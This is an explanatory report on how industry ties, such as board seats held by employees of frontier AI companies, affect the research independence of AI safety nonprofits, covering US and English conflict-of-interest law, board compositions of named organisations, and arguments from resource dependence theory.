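# Industry ties on the boards of AI safety nonprofits and research independence

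## What a nonprofit board decides and what counts as an industry tie

An AI safety nonprofit is a charity or similar body whose main work is research, evaluation, grants or advocacy on the risks of advanced AI. Much of that work concerns a few frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Some of these nonprofits have people from those companies on their boards. Supporters argue that these directors bring technical knowledge, influence inside the companies, and access, meaning the use of models, data, staff or internal documents that only a company can grant. Critics argue that they skew what a nonprofit studies and what it is willing to publish. The dispute is about research independence, which is the freedom to choose questions and methods, publish results and state conclusions without regard to the interests of the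 party under study.

A person or nonprofit has an industry tie if a board seat, job, advisory role, shareholding, close family relationship or funding links them to a company whose interests the nonprofit's work affects.

### What the board decides and what it leaves to staff

Directors, whom many charities call trustees, are the voting members of a nonprofit's governing board. California law is a useful example because many AI safety nonprofits work in the San Francisco Bay Area. The state's Attorney General also holds that nonprofits from elsewhere must follow parts of that law if they do business in California, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*.

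Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director* quotes Section 5210 of California's Corporations Code, which puts all corporate powers "under the ultimate direction of the board". The board may delegate day-to-day management to staff, a committee or an outside firm, but it may not delegate governing. Adler & Colvin's *What Every Nonprofit Board Member Should Know* describes a case in which a California court threw out an arrangement that gave a manager complete control of the corporation's property and required only periodic reports to the board.

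The board's greatest power is probably the choice of chief executive. Directors usually appoint the officers and can dismiss them. An older edition of the California Attorney General's *Guide for Charities* says the board or one of its committees must also review the chief executive's pay at hiring, at renewal and whenever it changes. The New York Attorney General (2026) tells prospective board members to take part in selecting senior leaders and reviewing their performance. The board also sets strategy and approves the budget, which at a research nonprofit determines which teams grow and which close. Its general authority extends to large gifts and to policies on publication and conflicts of interest, though boards differ in how much they delegate. A board might require its own vote on any gift above a set sum, or on any contract that lets a company read a report before release.

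Staff normally control individual findings, since they design the tests, run them and write them up. A board member who dislikes a result has no ordinary procedure for changing it. The board influences research more slowly, by choosing a chief executive with certain instincts or by funding one programme while underfunding another.

Runquist's *Duties and Liabilities of Directors of Nonprofits* (2014) explains that directors act as a body, through resolutions, so a company employee on a board of seven has one vote in seven. California permits a board of one, though most charities have three or more directors. Each director in California also has an "absolute right", which needs no majority, to inspect and copy the corporation's records and documents at any reasonable time. At a nonprofit that tests a company's models, those records can include unpublished results and plans for the next round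 of tests, which an employee of the company could see as a director even after losing every vote.

### The duties of care and loyalty

Directors owe the nonprofit two main legal duties. The duty of care requires them to give the attention that an ordinarily prudent person would give in a similar position. The California Attorney General says directors should attend meetings, ask for the information they need and use their own judgement when they vote. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in what they believe to be the nonprofit's best interest and not to seek personal benefit from its activities or resources. NEO Law Group's *Nonprofit Compliance* (2026) adds a duty of obedience to the law and to the nonprofit's own rules.

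In principle, the duty of loyalty is broad enough to cover a director who steers a study away from an employer's product, but the detailed rules are mostly about money. California's self-dealing statute, section 5233, applies to a contract or other action that affects a charity's assets or income, when the charity is a party and a director has a material financial interest. A typical example is a charity that rents its office from one of its directors. The deal may go ahead if the other directors, knowing all the material facts, find that it is fair, that the charity is entering it for its own benefit and that reasonable effort would not have produced better terms. The interested director's vote does not count.

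Section 5234 of the *California Code, Corporations Code* (FindLaw), which covers people who sit on two boards, also concerns contracts and transactions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, similarly focuses on transactions in its model policy for charities. The stated purpose of the *Sample Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) is to protect a charity when it considers a transaction that might benefit an insider.

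Self-dealing law covers transactions, so it hardly applies when a nonprofit drops a critical paragraph about a company from a research report, because no money leaves the charity and no director receives a payment. A suit for breach of charitable trust is possible when an organisation departs from its charitable purpose, but the Attorney General's guide describes such suits as a way to recover lost charitable assets, and it is hard to see how a court would assign a monetary value to a missing paragraph. If a company hires the nonprofit to test a model, however, a director with a large stake in that company may well have a material financial interest in the contract. Section 5233 would then govern the contract, but not what the testers write.

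A director has a conflict of interest when a second interest could improperly influence their judgement, whether or not it does. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, also uses the word "could" in its definition in *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in charities* (2026). ICAEW, a British accountancy body, gives the example of a trustee whose spouse offers to work for the charity at half the market rate. The trustee has a conflict even though the charity would save money.

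A director who works at an AI company has a conflict of interest whenever the board takes up a matter that affects the company. Showing that the director is biased requires separate evidence that the job changed a decision. The conflict exists even if the director's votes have never been biased.

### How US rules treat a director from a company under study

Suppose a director earns a salary from a frontier AI company, owns a few of its shares, takes no pay from the nonprofit, and votes on the budget of the team that tests the company's models. Two US rules seem like they should apply.

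California keeps people on a charity's payroll from controlling its board by allowing "interested persons" to fill no more than 49 per cent of the seats. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5227* defines an interested person as anyone the charity has paid for services in the previous twelve months, apart from reasonable pay for serving as a director, or a close relative of that person. The nonprofit's salaried chief executive therefore counts towards the limit if she has a seat. The imagined director is not "interested", because the definition doesn't cover pay from an outside employer. The same would be true of six colleagues from the same company, so a board that consisted entirely of one company's employees would comply.

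The other rule belongs to form 990, the annual return that larger US charities file with the IRS and that the public can read. Line 1b asks for the number of "independent" voting members. The IRS counts a director as independent only if four conditions held all year:

1. The director received no pay as an officer or employee of the nonprofit or of a related organisation (broadly, one in the same chain of control), and no reportable pay from an outsider for services to either.
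2. The director received no more than $10,000 from them as an independent contractor, apart from reasonable pay for board service.
3. Neither the director nor a family member took part, directly or through another organisation, in a transaction with the nonprofit that belongs on Schedule L, the form's list of dealings with insiders.
4. The same holds for comparable transactions with related organisations.

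The imagined director meets the conditions on pay, because a company is not a related organisation just because it employs a director. The company can even lend the director to the nonprofit. In one of the IRS's examples, a law firm keeps paying an attorney who works full time as vice-president and board member of a legal aid society, and she can still qualify as independent.

Schedule L is the more likely obstacle, but it depends more on ownership than on employment. In another IRS example, a law firm charges a charity $120,000. A director who is an associate attorney at the firm keeps independent status. A director who owns more than 35 per cent of the firm loses it, but very few people own that much of a frontier AI company.

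The director could arguably lose the label "independent" in one narrow case, when their employer both donates to the nonprofit and does substantial business with it. In a draft of the Schedule L instructions, the IRS treats a donor of $5,000 or more in the year as an interested person if it appears on the charity's list of contributors. The donor's business with the charity then becomes reportable above certain thresholds, such as $100,000 in total payments a year. Even then, the schedule would list the company as "substantial contributor" instead of by name, and ordinary purchases from a publicly traded company on the terms it offers the public are exempt.

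A return that lists all seven directors as independent means that none of them had significant financial dealings with the nonprofit, but it is not evidence about their dealings with AI companies. The IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* page warns that the form's definition of "independent" will differ from others, including those in state law and in a charity's own conflict policy.

On line 12a of the form, a nonprofit reports whether it has a written conflict of interest policy. For this question, a conflict arises when someone in authority can benefit financially from a decision, including through a closely associated business. The director's shares might create a conflict if the board voted on something that could change the company's value. Competing duties to two organisations don't count without a material financial interest. The nonprofit answers only yes or no about whether the policy exists,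 and federal tax law generally does not require a charity to have one.

English charity regulation uses a wider definition. The Charity Commission's *Managing conflicts of interest in a charity* covers "loyalty conflicts" as well as financial ones, and its common examples include a trustee's employer and the organisation that appointed the trustee. Under that test, the imagined director has a conflict whenever a board decision involves the employer, whether or not the director holds shares. Some American advice is similar. The Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023* suggests that grantmakers add non-economic conflicts to the IRS's sample policy.

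### The kinds of tie, by power over the nonprofit

The table lists the ties roughly from strongest to weakest. The order applies to a board of ordinary size on which the company has at most one seat.

| Tie | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Funding that the nonprofit could not replace | No vote, but the company can shrink or close the nonprofit by stopping payment |
| Free computing or model use on which the work depends | No vote, but the company can halt particular projects or attach terms to them |
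| Seat reserved for a member company | A vote, a view of internal papers, and the company's right to choose who holds both |
| Company executive's seat | A vote, a view of internal papers, and often a say over the company's money and access |
| Rank-and-file researcher's seat | The same vote and the same papers, with little say over what the company gives |
| Director's shareholding | No extra power, but a personal reason to use an existing vote in the company's favour |
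| Director's family link | No extra power, and a reason that varies with the relative's position |
| Adviser without a vote | Persuasion |

The size of a tie can change its place in this order. A grant worth 2 per cent of a budget belongs near the bottom, and reserved seats that form a majority belong at the top, since whoever fills them controls the board. The law treats the executive and the researcher the same once they are on the board, but they differ in what they can do outside it. The researcher may be a critic of her employer, though the employer still decides her pay and promotion. Motive also doesn't always match power. A founder who has left a company but kept a large block of shares may have more to lose from a damaging report than any current employee on the board.

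Some ties are also more visible than others. A reserved seat shows up on Form 990, because the nonprofit must report on line 7a whether anyone outside the board has the right to appoint directors, and describe who does. On line 2, it must report business relationships between directors, which include one director being an officer of the company where another works, but not both being ordinary employees there.

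Free computing is much harder to find in a nonprofit's filings. The IRS tells charities to leave donated services and the donated use of equipment or facilities out of reported contributions. In its example, a hotel lets a relief charity use its rooms for free, and the charity leaves the gift out of its statement of revenue. Free computing time and free model use seem to fall under the same exclusion. If so, a nonprofit could rely on a company for both and report no contribution from it.

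### Five points where influence can enter research

An industry tie matters to research independence only if it influences the research. It can influence the choice of question, the method, access to data, publication and public statements. For example, a tie could affect any of these when a nonprofit studies whether a new model would help an amateur break into computer networks.

Research starts with a choice of which risks and which companies' models to study. The board's control of strategy and budget directly affects that choice. Influence at this stage is also the hardest to detect, because critics have no report to check if a study never begins.

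Method covers how many attempts the testers make, which version of the model they use and what they count as a success. Staff normally decide these things, so a director has little influence over them. A company that supplies the model has more influence because it can offer only a version with the safeguards on.

The company largely controls access to data. The testers may need the model before its release, or records of how customers have used it. A nonprofit that hopes to get such access again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody from the company sits on the nonprofit's board.

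Publication decisions cover whether, when, and how fully results are released. Board policy can settle them in advance, as can a contract that gives a company the right to review the text or remove confidential details.

The public statement is what the nonprofit's leaders tell journalists and lawmakers about the work, including whether they support a bill that the company opposes. The press release can be mild even when the tests are sound and the report is complete. The chief executive usually decides what to say publicly and answers to the board for that decision.

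## Which AI safety organisations have company people on their boards

Employees of frontier AI companies sit on the boards of some AI safety organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research, and the Partnership on AI, where companies meet charities and academics, have the most. Most groups that test models or do technical research have no known board members from these companies, although the head of one such group joined the board that controls OpenAI in September 2026.

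The table covers nine organisations and leaves out ties known to have ended. The last column gives the date of the board list, tax return or other public statement behind each entry.

| Body | What it does | Directors with ties | Kind of tie | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Funds research on cooperation by AI systems | 3 of 6: Allan Dafoe, Thore Graepel, Eric Horvitz | Jobs at Google DeepMind (two) and Microsoft (one) | May 2026 |
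| Partnership on AI | Brings companies, charities and academics together on AI practice and policy | At least 6 of 17: Natasha Crampton, Sara Duffer, Jerremy Holland, Helen King, Rob Sherman, Brittany Smith | Posts at Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI respectively | November 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Advocacy and grants on large-scale risks from AI | 2 of 5: Victoria Krakovna, Jaan Tallinn | Job at Google DeepMind; investment in Anthropic (neither is on the institute's board list) | July 2026 for the board; the ties are older knowledge |
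| Alignment Research Center | Theoretical research on aligning AI with human interests | 1 of 3: Paul Christiano | Seat on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI | September 2026 |
| GovAI | Research on AI policy | None known among 4 | | November 2026 |
| METR | Tests advanced AI agents | None known among the 2 named below | The organisation itself gets free model use from companies | June to November 2026 |
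| Redwood Research | Research on managing AI systems that act against human interests | None known among 3 | The organisation itself buys model use from OpenAI | End of 2024 |
| FAR.AI | AI security research | None known among the 4 named below | | July and August 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI | Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, who may or may not have a board vote | Adviser to xAI and Scale AI for token pay | November 2024 and April 2025 |

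No one appears to have published a systematic count of AI safety boards with company seats, and the nine organisations in the table are a poor basis for estimating one because they are prominent and were not chosen at random. The table leaves out Constellation, Epoch AI, Apollo Research, LawZero, Transluce, MATS (a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors) and many smaller groups. It shows that company seats are normal at some nonprofits and that others have none, but a seat is not evidence that anyone's research changed.

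"None known" is also weak evidence that a board has no industry ties. Websites usually list one job title per director, and tax returns don't routinely list a director's outside employer. Neither normally shows whether a director owns shares in Anthropic or has a spouse at OpenAI, so the table probably undercounts shareholdings and family links.

Excluding past ties also affects the count. Two of GovAI's four directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Counting former directors of AI companies would raise the share of GovAI's directors with company ties from zero to half.

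### The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Partnership on AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. It pays for research on the skills that help people, AI systems and organisations cooperate. In 2021, while it was still being set up, it named five prospective trustees, including Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic that year and runs it. The announcement doesn't establish that Amodei ever took the seat, and he was not among the six trustees in May 2026.

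Three of those six worked for large AI developers. Dafoe and Graepel were at Google DeepMind, and Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The other three were Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador; and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, the main funder. If every trustee has one vote and the chair has no casting vote, the three company employees can together block a proposal but can't pass one. They also work for two companies that compete with each other.

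Graepel joined most recently of the three. *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) announced his appointment on 30 October 2025, soon after he had returned to Google DeepMind. It says he co-wrote two of the papers that launched cooperative AI as a field. His case illustrates a practical difficulty for a specialist charity, because some of the people who know its subject best work for the companies.

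The foundation's advisers have a similar profile. Of the seven listed in May 2026, three worked at Google DeepMind, one of whom also held a university post, and a fourth worked at OpenAI. Advisers have no vote, but they can influence which questions a funder considers promising.

The Partnership on AI has more company directors, but they make up a smaller share of its board. Its *Our Team* page listed 17 directors on 29 November 2026. Six came from Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, one from each. The page gave no affiliation for three others, including the chair, Jatin Aythora, so six is a minimum. The rest include people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation, Brown University and the University of Pretoria, and a vice-chair from the bank Capital One.

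Large technology companies founded the partnership in 2016 as a place to work with outsiders, so company seats are part of its design. The company members hold six of the 17 votes, too few to pass or block an ordinary motion even if all six, who work for rival companies, voted together. Some of them have also held leadership roles. Holland, of Apple, is a former chair, and Smith, of OpenAI, chairs the development committee, which at American charities usually handles fundraising.

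### GovAI and its recusal rule

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies policy on advanced AI. Allan Dafoe founded it and was its first director. He then became head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and chaired GovAI's advisory board while he worked at the company.

An undated page describes how GovAI was governed while Effective Ventures, a larger charity, was its fiscal sponsor, lending it legal and charitable status while it set itself up. The trustees of Effective Ventures had formal authority over GovAI, but Ben Garfinkel, who ran GovAI, made most of the important decisions. Dafoe led an advisory board that could only make recommendations. GovAI had promised to follow them, though, and planned to turn the advisory board into its board of trustees once it became independent.

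GovAI acknowledged that dual roles like his called for care over conflicts of interest, and it adopted a recusal rule with two levels:

1. GovAI would ask a person with a moderate or strong conflict to withdraw from the decision.
2. If the conflict was strong, GovAI would also ask that person not to offer opinions or any other input that could plausibly bias the decision.

The second level addresses a weakness of ordinary recusal. A founder everyone respects can settle a point by arguing it for half an hour and then abstain from the vote.

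GovAI did not define the rule's terms "moderate" and "strong" on the page, or name the person who would decide which applied. The rule covered "team members and affiliates", which might not include the advisory board, although the rule came directly after the description of Dafoe's job and was presumably written with him in mind. The page has no record of anyone using it. Applying it strictly would also have been awkward, because so much AI policy affects DeepMind that a chair who withdrew from all of it could have done little of the job.

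Dafoe's position linked DeepMind to GovAI, but DeepMind had no financial influence over it. GovAI took no donations from for-profit organisations at the time, and most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder.

GovAI's board looked quite different by late November 2026. GovAI's *Team* names four directors:

- Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University
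- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at the University of Cambridge
- Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur

GovAI does not describe any of them as an employee of an AI company. It lists Dafoe as an affiliate and gives his job as senior director of frontier strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. Three other affiliates also work there.

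GovAI gives no reason for the change, so the change doesn't show whether the recusal rule worked. Dafoe may have left for lack of time, or the new charity may have wanted a cleaner structure. The change does show that GovAI could stay connected to its founder, and to whatever he knows about the inside of a company, without giving him a board seat.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and funds research on its risks. Its *Our people* page listed five directors in May 2026: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn. The list was unchanged in July.

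Krakovna has long been a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The institute's board list describes both only as board members and gives no outside employer or investment. A reader relying on that list would find no industry ties and could not tell whether Krakovna still works at DeepMind or Tallinn still holds a stake in Anthropic.

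The two ties would create different incentives. Google DeepMind decides Krakovna's pay and promotion. Anthropic has no such power over Tallinn, but he has an interest in the company's value, which a law that slowed AI development might reduce.

Despite these ties, the institute has taken positions that are bad for both companies' business. In March 2023, while Krakovna and Tallinn were both on its board, it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. This counts against the simple claim that company ties stop a nonprofit from criticising the industry. Detecting a subtler effect, such as gentler treatment of Anthropic than of OpenAI, would require comparing what the institute has published about each.

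### Boards of the testing and research groups

METR studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on course to lose control of them. It has no known AI company employees on its board. Such an appointment would be especially sensitive because METR's assessments can embarrass a company directly. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces data from METR's 2024 tax return, lists Adam Gleave as an unpaid director. *Adam Gleave*, a biography under METR's former name, ARC Evals, still described him as a board member in July 2026. METR's *Emma Abele* also describes Abele as a board member. She helped set METR up as an independent nonprofit and has been on leave since February 2025.

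METR's board may have no company people on it, but the organisation itself has industry ties. METR reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon had provided access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and under its conflict policy it discloses, in its assessments of companies, any conflict it could not remove. A company could still make METR's work harder or more expensive by withdrawing free model use.

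Gleave's main job is running FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. According to *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, its board in July 2026 consisted of Gleave, Lawrence Chan and Sawyer Bernath. A page from August, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, also lists Bri Treece as a board member. Neither page gives an outside employer for Chan, Bernath or Treece. FAR.AI's entry in the table is therefore based on less evidence than GovAI's, because GovAI describes what each director does.

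Redwood Research works on ways to manage AI systems that might act against human interests. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists four directors during 2024: chief executive Buck Shlegeris (under his legal first name, Michael), chair Nate Thomas, Ammon Bartram, and Ajeya Cotra, who left in August. A copy of the tax return on Siviq, a website that publishes nonprofit tax data, lists three voting board members, two of them classed as independent. That label covers only their dealings with Redwood.

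Thomas is also chief executive of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. Redwood had run Constellation as a programme, and in 2024 it transferred a grant and building improvements worth about $680,000 to the new, separate organisation. Both organisations are nonprofits, so this tie does not meet the definition of an industry tie.

Redwood's visible link to a frontier AI company was as a customer. In 2024 it paid OpenAI $150,018, about 5 per cent of its spending that year, to use OpenAI's models in experiments. The conflict procedure in the same return covers contracts and transactions in which a director or officer has a financial interest. If an OpenAI employee joined the board, that procedure might apply to buying access to OpenAI's models, but it would not obviously apply to a discussion of which company's safety measures to criticise.

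The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which now does theoretical research, listed three directors in September 2026: Shlegeris, Ben Hoskin and Paul Christiano, who is also its executive director. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). METR began as ARC's evaluation team and became a separate nonprofit in 2024. The copy of ARC's return on Siviq records a transfer of almost $4.5 million for the spin-off.

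ARC would look more exposed to company influence if it still tested OpenAI's models, but its work is now theoretical, so it has no test results to soften. However, Christiano has much more control over ARC's research than an ordinary outside director would, because he runs the organisation and also votes on its board.

The tax returns suggest that ordinary board members can spend very little time on the role. In 2024, when Jacob Hilton was ARC's president and Christiano was only a board member, ARC put each board member's time at a quarter of an hour a week, or about 13 hours a year. Redwood reported two hours a week for directors other than its chief executive. Someone who gives a nonprofit 13 hours a year can vote on the budget and help choose a chief executive, but is unlikely to know much about how staff design a particular experiment.

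### Holden Karnofsky's funder and family links

A tie can be well known in the field and still barely appear in a nonprofit's filings, as with Holden Karnofsky. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, was for a time its co-chief executive, and held posts at two of the nonprofits in the table. Redwood's returns list him as treasurer in 2021 and 2022 and as a director until November 2023. He was also secretary and treasurer of ARC, according to Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits.

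He therefore had two outside connections at once, one of them to philanthropic funding. Cause IQ lists a $1.25 million grant to ARC from Good Ventures, a foundation that made grants on Open Philanthropy's advice. Having a funder on its board can make a nonprofit less independent of that funder, but this was not an industry tie.

Holden Karnofsky had a conflict of interest as an officer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. ARC's evaluation team tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, so his wife had a large interest in one of the companies under test. This was a conflict whether or not Karnofsky ever discussed a test with anybody. No public evidence shows that he influenced the results.

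ARC did disclose one of Karnofsky's relationships on its 2022 return. According to the text on Siviq, he and Christiano, then ARC's president, "served together as directors of Redwood Research", another charity. ARC probably included this because line 2 of Form 990 covers relationships among a nonprofit's own leaders. That line does not cover a spouse who works elsewhere, and the form had no obvious place to report his marriage to someone at a company whose models ARC was testing. Karnofsky had disclosed the marriage in his own writing.

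He had left both boards by the time he joined Anthropic's staff in early 2025. He left Redwood's board in 2023, according to its tax return, and ARC's board list for 2024 does not include him. While he served on the boards, his tie to Anthropic was through his family, so a count of company employees on boards would have missed him.

### Dan Hendrycks's advisory roles

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety and is its executive director. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a biography for an AI conference in Singapore, describes him as safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, since 2023. He had a symbolic salary of one dollar and no shares. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data that other companies use to train their models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quotes his statement that this role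 paid "$12 a year instead of $1", again with no shares.

These terms remove nearly all the direct financial interest, which is the focus of most American conflict rules, but they leave the working relationship in place. An adviser may want to keep the company's trust, or may come to see its problems as the company does, even if he is unpaid. The same relationship could also let him press for safer practices at a company that had no reason to listen to outsiders.

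It also matters that the head of the nonprofit took a role at xAI, rather than xAI placing an employee on the nonprofit's board. As head of the nonprofit, he has more influence over its daily research than most board members do. However, "executive director" is a staff title and does not by itself mean that he votes on the board.

Hendrycks had earlier faced criticism for holding a stake in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models, while helping to draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Critics argued that he stood to gain because the bill would create demand for such tools. The alleged bias was therefore against the large AI developers that the bill would have regulated. Hendrycks responded that he would sell his stake and continue as an unpaid adviser. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

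The nonprofit has since hired from xAI as well. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced that Kim, an early xAI employee who had also worked at Scale AI, would lead its research mission and strategy. The presidency is a staff post, and Kim no longer works at either company. Early employees of start-ups often keep shares after they leave, but the announcement has no information about whether Kim did.

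### The Frontier Model Forum and the OpenAI Foundation

Two other nonprofits have strong company links but don't belong in the count. One is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 as an industry body for work on AI safety. Its members are AI companies and part of its job is to represent them, so company people on its board are unsurprising.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls and owns a large stake in OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds OpenAI's models. Its directors are supposed to govern the company, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Because the foundation's board members share control of a frontier AI company, the table lists Christiano's seat on that board as an industry tie at ARC and has no separate row for the foundation.

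## The case for company people on safety boards

Supporters of company seats argue that a few companies will build the most capable AI systems whether or not safety nonprofits deal with them. A nonprofit that wants its research to affect those systems needs people who know how the companies work and have their trust. A director employed at one of them can say which problems are still open, introduce the staff to the right engineers and urge colleagues to use the findings. Supporters think the research gains more from this knowledge and access than it loses from the conflict of interest, particularly if company employees hold only one or two of several votes.

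Nonprofits with company people on their boards have published little in defence of the practice. The fullest statement of the argument comes from the opposite case, where a funder worried about AI risk took a seat on a developer's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote, in explaining a grant to OpenAI, that close involvement with a leading developer "is likely one of the most effective avenues available to us" for increasing the amount of safety research. It argued that such developers employed many of the best researchers, that working with them would teach the funder which interventions were promising, and that their support would make safety a more respectable career. A nonprofit could give much the same reasons for inviting a company researcher onto its own board.

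### What a company director could add

The most obvious benefit of having company people on a board is their current technical knowledge. Suppose a nonprofit plans a two-year study of whether AI models hide their reasoning from monitoring software. A director who works as a researcher at a frontier AI company may know that developers have already abandoned the training method the study assumes. She owes her employer confidentiality, so she may be able to say only that the project looks dated. An adviser without a board seat could give the same warning, probably earlier, since some directors spend only a few hours a year on the role.

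This knowledge should also help in choosing research problems, and a vote matters here because an adviser can recommend closing a weak programme, but the board approves the budget. The board also hires the chief executive, and directors with no technical background may struggle to judge whether a research leader is any good. This is a strong reason to have experts on the board, but a weaker reason to have company employees, because a professor or a former employee could judge the same candidate.

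A board member who works at an AI company may also know who grants early access to models, and can vouch that the nonprofit will keep secrets. They can do this by email, without a board vote. METR gets model access from five companies and has no known company employees on its board, so a nonprofit can get access without one, at least if it has METR's reputation. A new group unknown to the companies would gain more from the introduction.

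Company employees on a nonprofit's board can help its findings reach company decisions. A busy product team can ignore an outside report, but a director who has followed the study from the start can explain to colleagues why it matters. Her influence depends on her job at the company. The head of safety testing can change a test, while a junior researcher can only forward the report. A vote at the nonprofit gives neither of them more power at the company, although a director who approved the project may feel more responsible for seeing it used.

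Recruitment and credibility with engineers depend mostly on reputation. Good candidates may apply because a researcher they admire is involved, and engineers may read a critical report more carefully if someone they respect supports the organisation. A public list of advisers could provide much of this benefit, but prominent people might decline an advisory role and accept a directorship because it carries more prestige.

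The best argument for giving company people a vote may be that board members owe the nonprofit duties of care and loyalty. An adviser owes neither and can miss meetings freely. A nonprofit that needs sustained attention from a busy expert therefore has some reason to offer a seat, though it could instead pay an adviser and specify the hours in a contract.

### Resource dependence theory

Organisations of many kinds give board seats to outsiders whose help they need. The best-known explanation is resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace its account of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson. On this account, one organisation has power over another if it controls something that the other values and cannot get elsewhere. The dependence can be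 mutual, as when General Motors needed car bodies from Fisher Body, which needed General Motors to buy them.

According to the theory, managers try to secure what they need while giving up as little freedom as possible. Davis and Cobb arrange the main tactics from least to most constraining:

1. Find alternative suppliers, or grow large enough to have bargaining power.
2. Join a trade association or business group.
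3. Form an alliance or a joint venture.
4. Put a representative of the supplier on the board.
5. Merge with the supplier or buy it.

In resource dependence theory, giving a supplier a board seat is called co-optation. Davis and Cobb describe this as "trading sovereignty for support", in which the supplier gains a say in the organisation and therefore a stake in its survival. Hillman, Withers and Collins (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, also list boards among five ways to reduce dependence, along with political action and changes of chief executive.

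An AI safety nonprofit may depend on a company for early model access, computing power or money. Resource dependence theory predicts that the nonprofit will be tempted to offer the company a board seat when no one else can supply these things. This supports the claim that seats can secure access, but the company gets some control in return. The theory also suggests first trying tactics that give up less control, such as arranging to study models from several companies so that the nonprofit needs each of them less.

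Evidence for the theory is mixed. Much of the early support came from comparisons between whole industries, and Davis and Cobb warn that such patterns may not hold for individual firms. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared directors, although US law has banned this since 1914. They probably found this because their data put makers of drugs, soap and paint in one industry. By the 1990s, companies rarely gave board seats to major suppliers or customers. Executives tended to think this was a bad idea because directors owe a legal duty of loyalty to the company on whose board they sit. So large businesses, which the theory was meant to explain, mostly avoided the kind of seat that some AI safety nonprofits now offer.

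*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, by Drees and Heugens, pooled 147 studies and found that more dependent organisations were slightly more likely to have board interlocks, which are directors shared with another organisation. The standardised coefficient was 0.08, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in dependence went with a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in interlocks. Interlocks were in turn associated with more legitimacy (0.13) and autonomy (0.19).

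The result on autonomy helps defenders of company seats most, since critics expect a seat to reduce independence. But Drees and Heugens measured an organisation's freedom to use its own resources without regard to partners' demands. A manufacturer that gets a reliable supply of steel by sharing a director with the steelmaker has more autonomy in this sense, but that doesn't show whether it would publish a report that embarrassed the steelmaker. Wry (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, also found some truth in the complaint that management scholars use the theory more as a metaphor than as something to test.

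Research on nonprofits is more relevant here. In *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, Wang and Elfenbein (2026) used US tax returns from 2010 to 2021 to follow 5,442 charities that appointed a business executive to the board after at least two years without one. They compared each charity with similar ones that had appointed other kinds of directors. Contributions rose by about 12 per cent relative to the comparison group, with larger gains for more senior executives. Spending on programmes and pay for top staff also grew. The wording of mission statements changed modestly, which the researchers treat as neither good nor bad in itself.

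The 12 per cent may overstate the effect of the appointments. A charity that is about to grow may find it easier to attract an executive, and the study counted only executives who stayed for at least two years, which probably left out some appointments that went badly. *Fitting in as an outsider* (2022), a smaller study, similarly linked the number of outside directors at 230 US healthcare nonprofits to their revenue and public support.

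These studies make it plausible that well-connected directors bring in resources. However, they measured money, and most of the executives presumably had no stake in what their charity concluded. None tested whether a company director gets a research group better data or makes its work more useful.

### The argument from a small field

Few people have trained or tested the most capable models, and many of them work for the companies that built those models. A rule against company employees serving as directors would exclude all of these employees, including those who joined a company because they thought safety work would have the most effect there. It would treat a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in models the same as an executive responsible for selling them.

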